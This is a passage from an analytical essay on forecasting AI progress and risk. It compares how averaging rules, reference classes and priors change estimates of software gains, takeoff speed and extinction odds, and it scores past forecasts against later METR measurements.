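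The averaging rule can matter even within one reference class. For the share of resources that a newly intelligent species takes over, Freitas-Groff's weighted arithmetic mean is 6%, while his weighted geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is 0.014%, over 400 times lower. The exercise is more valuable for its method than for its totals. Freitas-Groff calls the work rough, and at least one printed average can't be right, because the average forecast of AI's share of the economy is given as 30.5%, below the lowest forecast of 34.3%.

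How he counts past inventions matters too. No invention has wiped out humanity, so the observed frequency is zero. He allows for the possibility with a statistical prior that amounts to

estimated chance = 0.5 / (n + 1),

where n is the number of threatening inventions so far. His lowest estimate, 0.61%, corresponds to 81 inventions. His highest, 6.3%, corresponds to about 7, which fits his alternative of counting broad categories of invention. Grouping the same history differently therefore changes the answer tenfold.

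Davidson's earlier report on semi-informative priors uses similar reasoning to forecast when human-level AI will arrive. It treats past research as a series of failed attempts and uses several reference classes to estimate the chance that the first attempt would succeed. If that chance is p and there have been n failures, the chance for the next attempt is

1 / (1/p + n).

Suppose each year counts as an attempt and 65 have failed. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 100, next year's chance is 1 in 165. If it was 1 in 1,000, next year's chance is 1 in 1,065. The failures narrow the gap between the two classes' estimates from tenfold to about 6.5-fold. Kokotajlo cites Davidson's classes as a proper use of the method because they are based on a data set. But they are used to forecast an arrival date, and forecasting speed requires different data.

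The same difficulties arise when a forecaster averages rates of software progress. Textbook algorithms improved by 28% a year at the largest problem size, while the estimates for AI are threefold and tenfold a year. If the pace stays constant, these rates give gains of about 3.4-fold, 243-fold and 100,000-fold over five years. With equal weights, the possible averages are as follows.

| Averaging rule | Gain after five years |
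|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the three gains | About 33,000-fold |
| Arithmetic mean of the yearly factors, compounded | About 2,400-fold |
| Geometric mean | About 440-fold |
| Median | 243-fold |

The arithmetic mean is almost exactly a third of the largest gain, so the other two estimates hardly affect it. The geometric mean gives all three estimates equal weight when gains are measured in doublings.

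Equal weights aren't neutral either because, as Hájek points out, the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. Threefold and tenfold are both estimates for AI, so weighting every estimate equally gives AI two-thirds of the weight and other software one-third. Giving AI and other software half each, then splitting AI's half evenly between its two estimates, lowers the geometric mean from 440 to about 130.

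Averaging can mislead even more when there is a feedback loop. With OpenAI's staff and compute as the research input, r is about 0.35 if AI software improved 1.5-fold a year and about 2.0 if it improved tenfold. The average of nearly 1.2 implies accelerating progress, but a forecaster who gives the two rates equal weight should think there is an even chance that progress fades. It is better to run the forecast separately for each rate and report how often takeoff is fast. In the five-year example, equal weights give a one-in-three chance of more than a thousandfold gain, without any averaging rule.

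### Scoring classes by later data

Forecasters could also weight each reference class by how accurate past forecasts based on it have been. Flyvbjerg's method works this way, since it uses the errors in old estimates to correct new ones. For AI, the record of past forecasts is short and hard to score.

Whether Cotra's 2020 forecast used a good reference class for software progress depends on how that progress is measured. Cotra started from a trend of 68% a year in image classifiers and lowered it to near 30%. Both numbers are too low compared with the later figure of 200% a year for language models, but that figure comes from years when training runs were growing. Progress in pre-training at a fixed scale is estimated at 50% to 100% a year. By that measure, the image classifier trend was about right and only the downward adjustment was a mistake.

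Forecasts of time horizons are easier to score because METR publishes its measurements. Extrapolated from late 2025, the three trends fitted to different periods gave horizons of about 8, 11 and 15 hours by April 2026, and METR measured at least 16. Suppose a forecaster gives the trends equal weight beforehand and treats a miss by a factor of two as one standard deviation. If the true horizon was 16 hours, the weights become 25%, 35% and 40%. If a factor of two is instead two standard deviations, they become about 8%, 33% and 59%. The most recent trend gets the most weight either way, but how much depends on the assumed measurement error.

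Scoring is better at eliminating forecasts than at ranking them. The simplest curve from Ge and colleagues has been ruled out because later models passed its ceiling. The forecasts of takeoff haven't resolved yet. AI 2027's first milestone isn't due until March 2027, and METR's question about a tripling in the growth of effective compute runs until 2029.

Even a reference class that has long produced accurate forecasts could stop doing so once hardware stops growing. A fairer test would use research groups that already work with fixed hardware, or contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun. Forecasters could record in advance what each class implies for the next two years of such work.
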